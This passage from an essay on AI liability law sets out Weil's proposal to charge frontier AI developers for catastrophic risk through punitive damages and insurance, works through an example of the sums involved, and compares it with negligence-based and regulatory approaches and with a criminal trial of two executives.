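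Strict liability alone would not deter the worst disasters because, as Shavell argued, no company can pay for them. Weil proposes charging companies for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that they can afford. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unpayable catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that does limited damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the company bear that cost on average, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. Weil would allow this without proof of malice or recklessness, which American courts normally require, and he supports compulsory insurance so that companies can pay.

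The proposal addresses the weakness of punishment after a rare disaster, because the company would pay while it and the victims still exist. But it again requires a court to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which is the estimate a court is least able to make. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right addition would be $1 billion. The judge or jury would have to choose between such figures just after an accident that made the larger disaster easier to imagine. Hindsight bias about the small accident could then inflate the penalty for a catastrophe that never happened. A regulator could reduce this danger by publishing risk estimates for each type of model in advance, though it would be no better than a court at measuring the probabilities.

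Other scholars think negligence deserves a larger role. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi argued that negligence law directs attention to the people who build AI systems and to how carefully they work. Under strict liability, a court has less reason to examine that work, and other developers may learn less from its judgments about how to be careful. The case for negligence is strongest where developers already know which precautions are useful, such as isolating tests from the internet. Weil's objection still applies to dangers that nobody knows how to control.

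In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits as a useful addition to regulation but not a replacement for it. Lawsuits can address dangers that legislators did not anticipate, while regulation can take effect before anyone is hurt and does not depend on a company's ability to pay. But regulators need to know about the danger, which is difficult when the companies hold most of the evidence.

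Weil's arguments for strict liability do not carry over to the criminal trial of the two executives. A company can insure against damages it owes without being at fault, or build them into its prices, but a person cannot insure against prison. Making civil damages easier to win might still take some pressure off criminal courts, because families would have another way to hold the company responsible when the evidence against its executives left a reasonable doubt.
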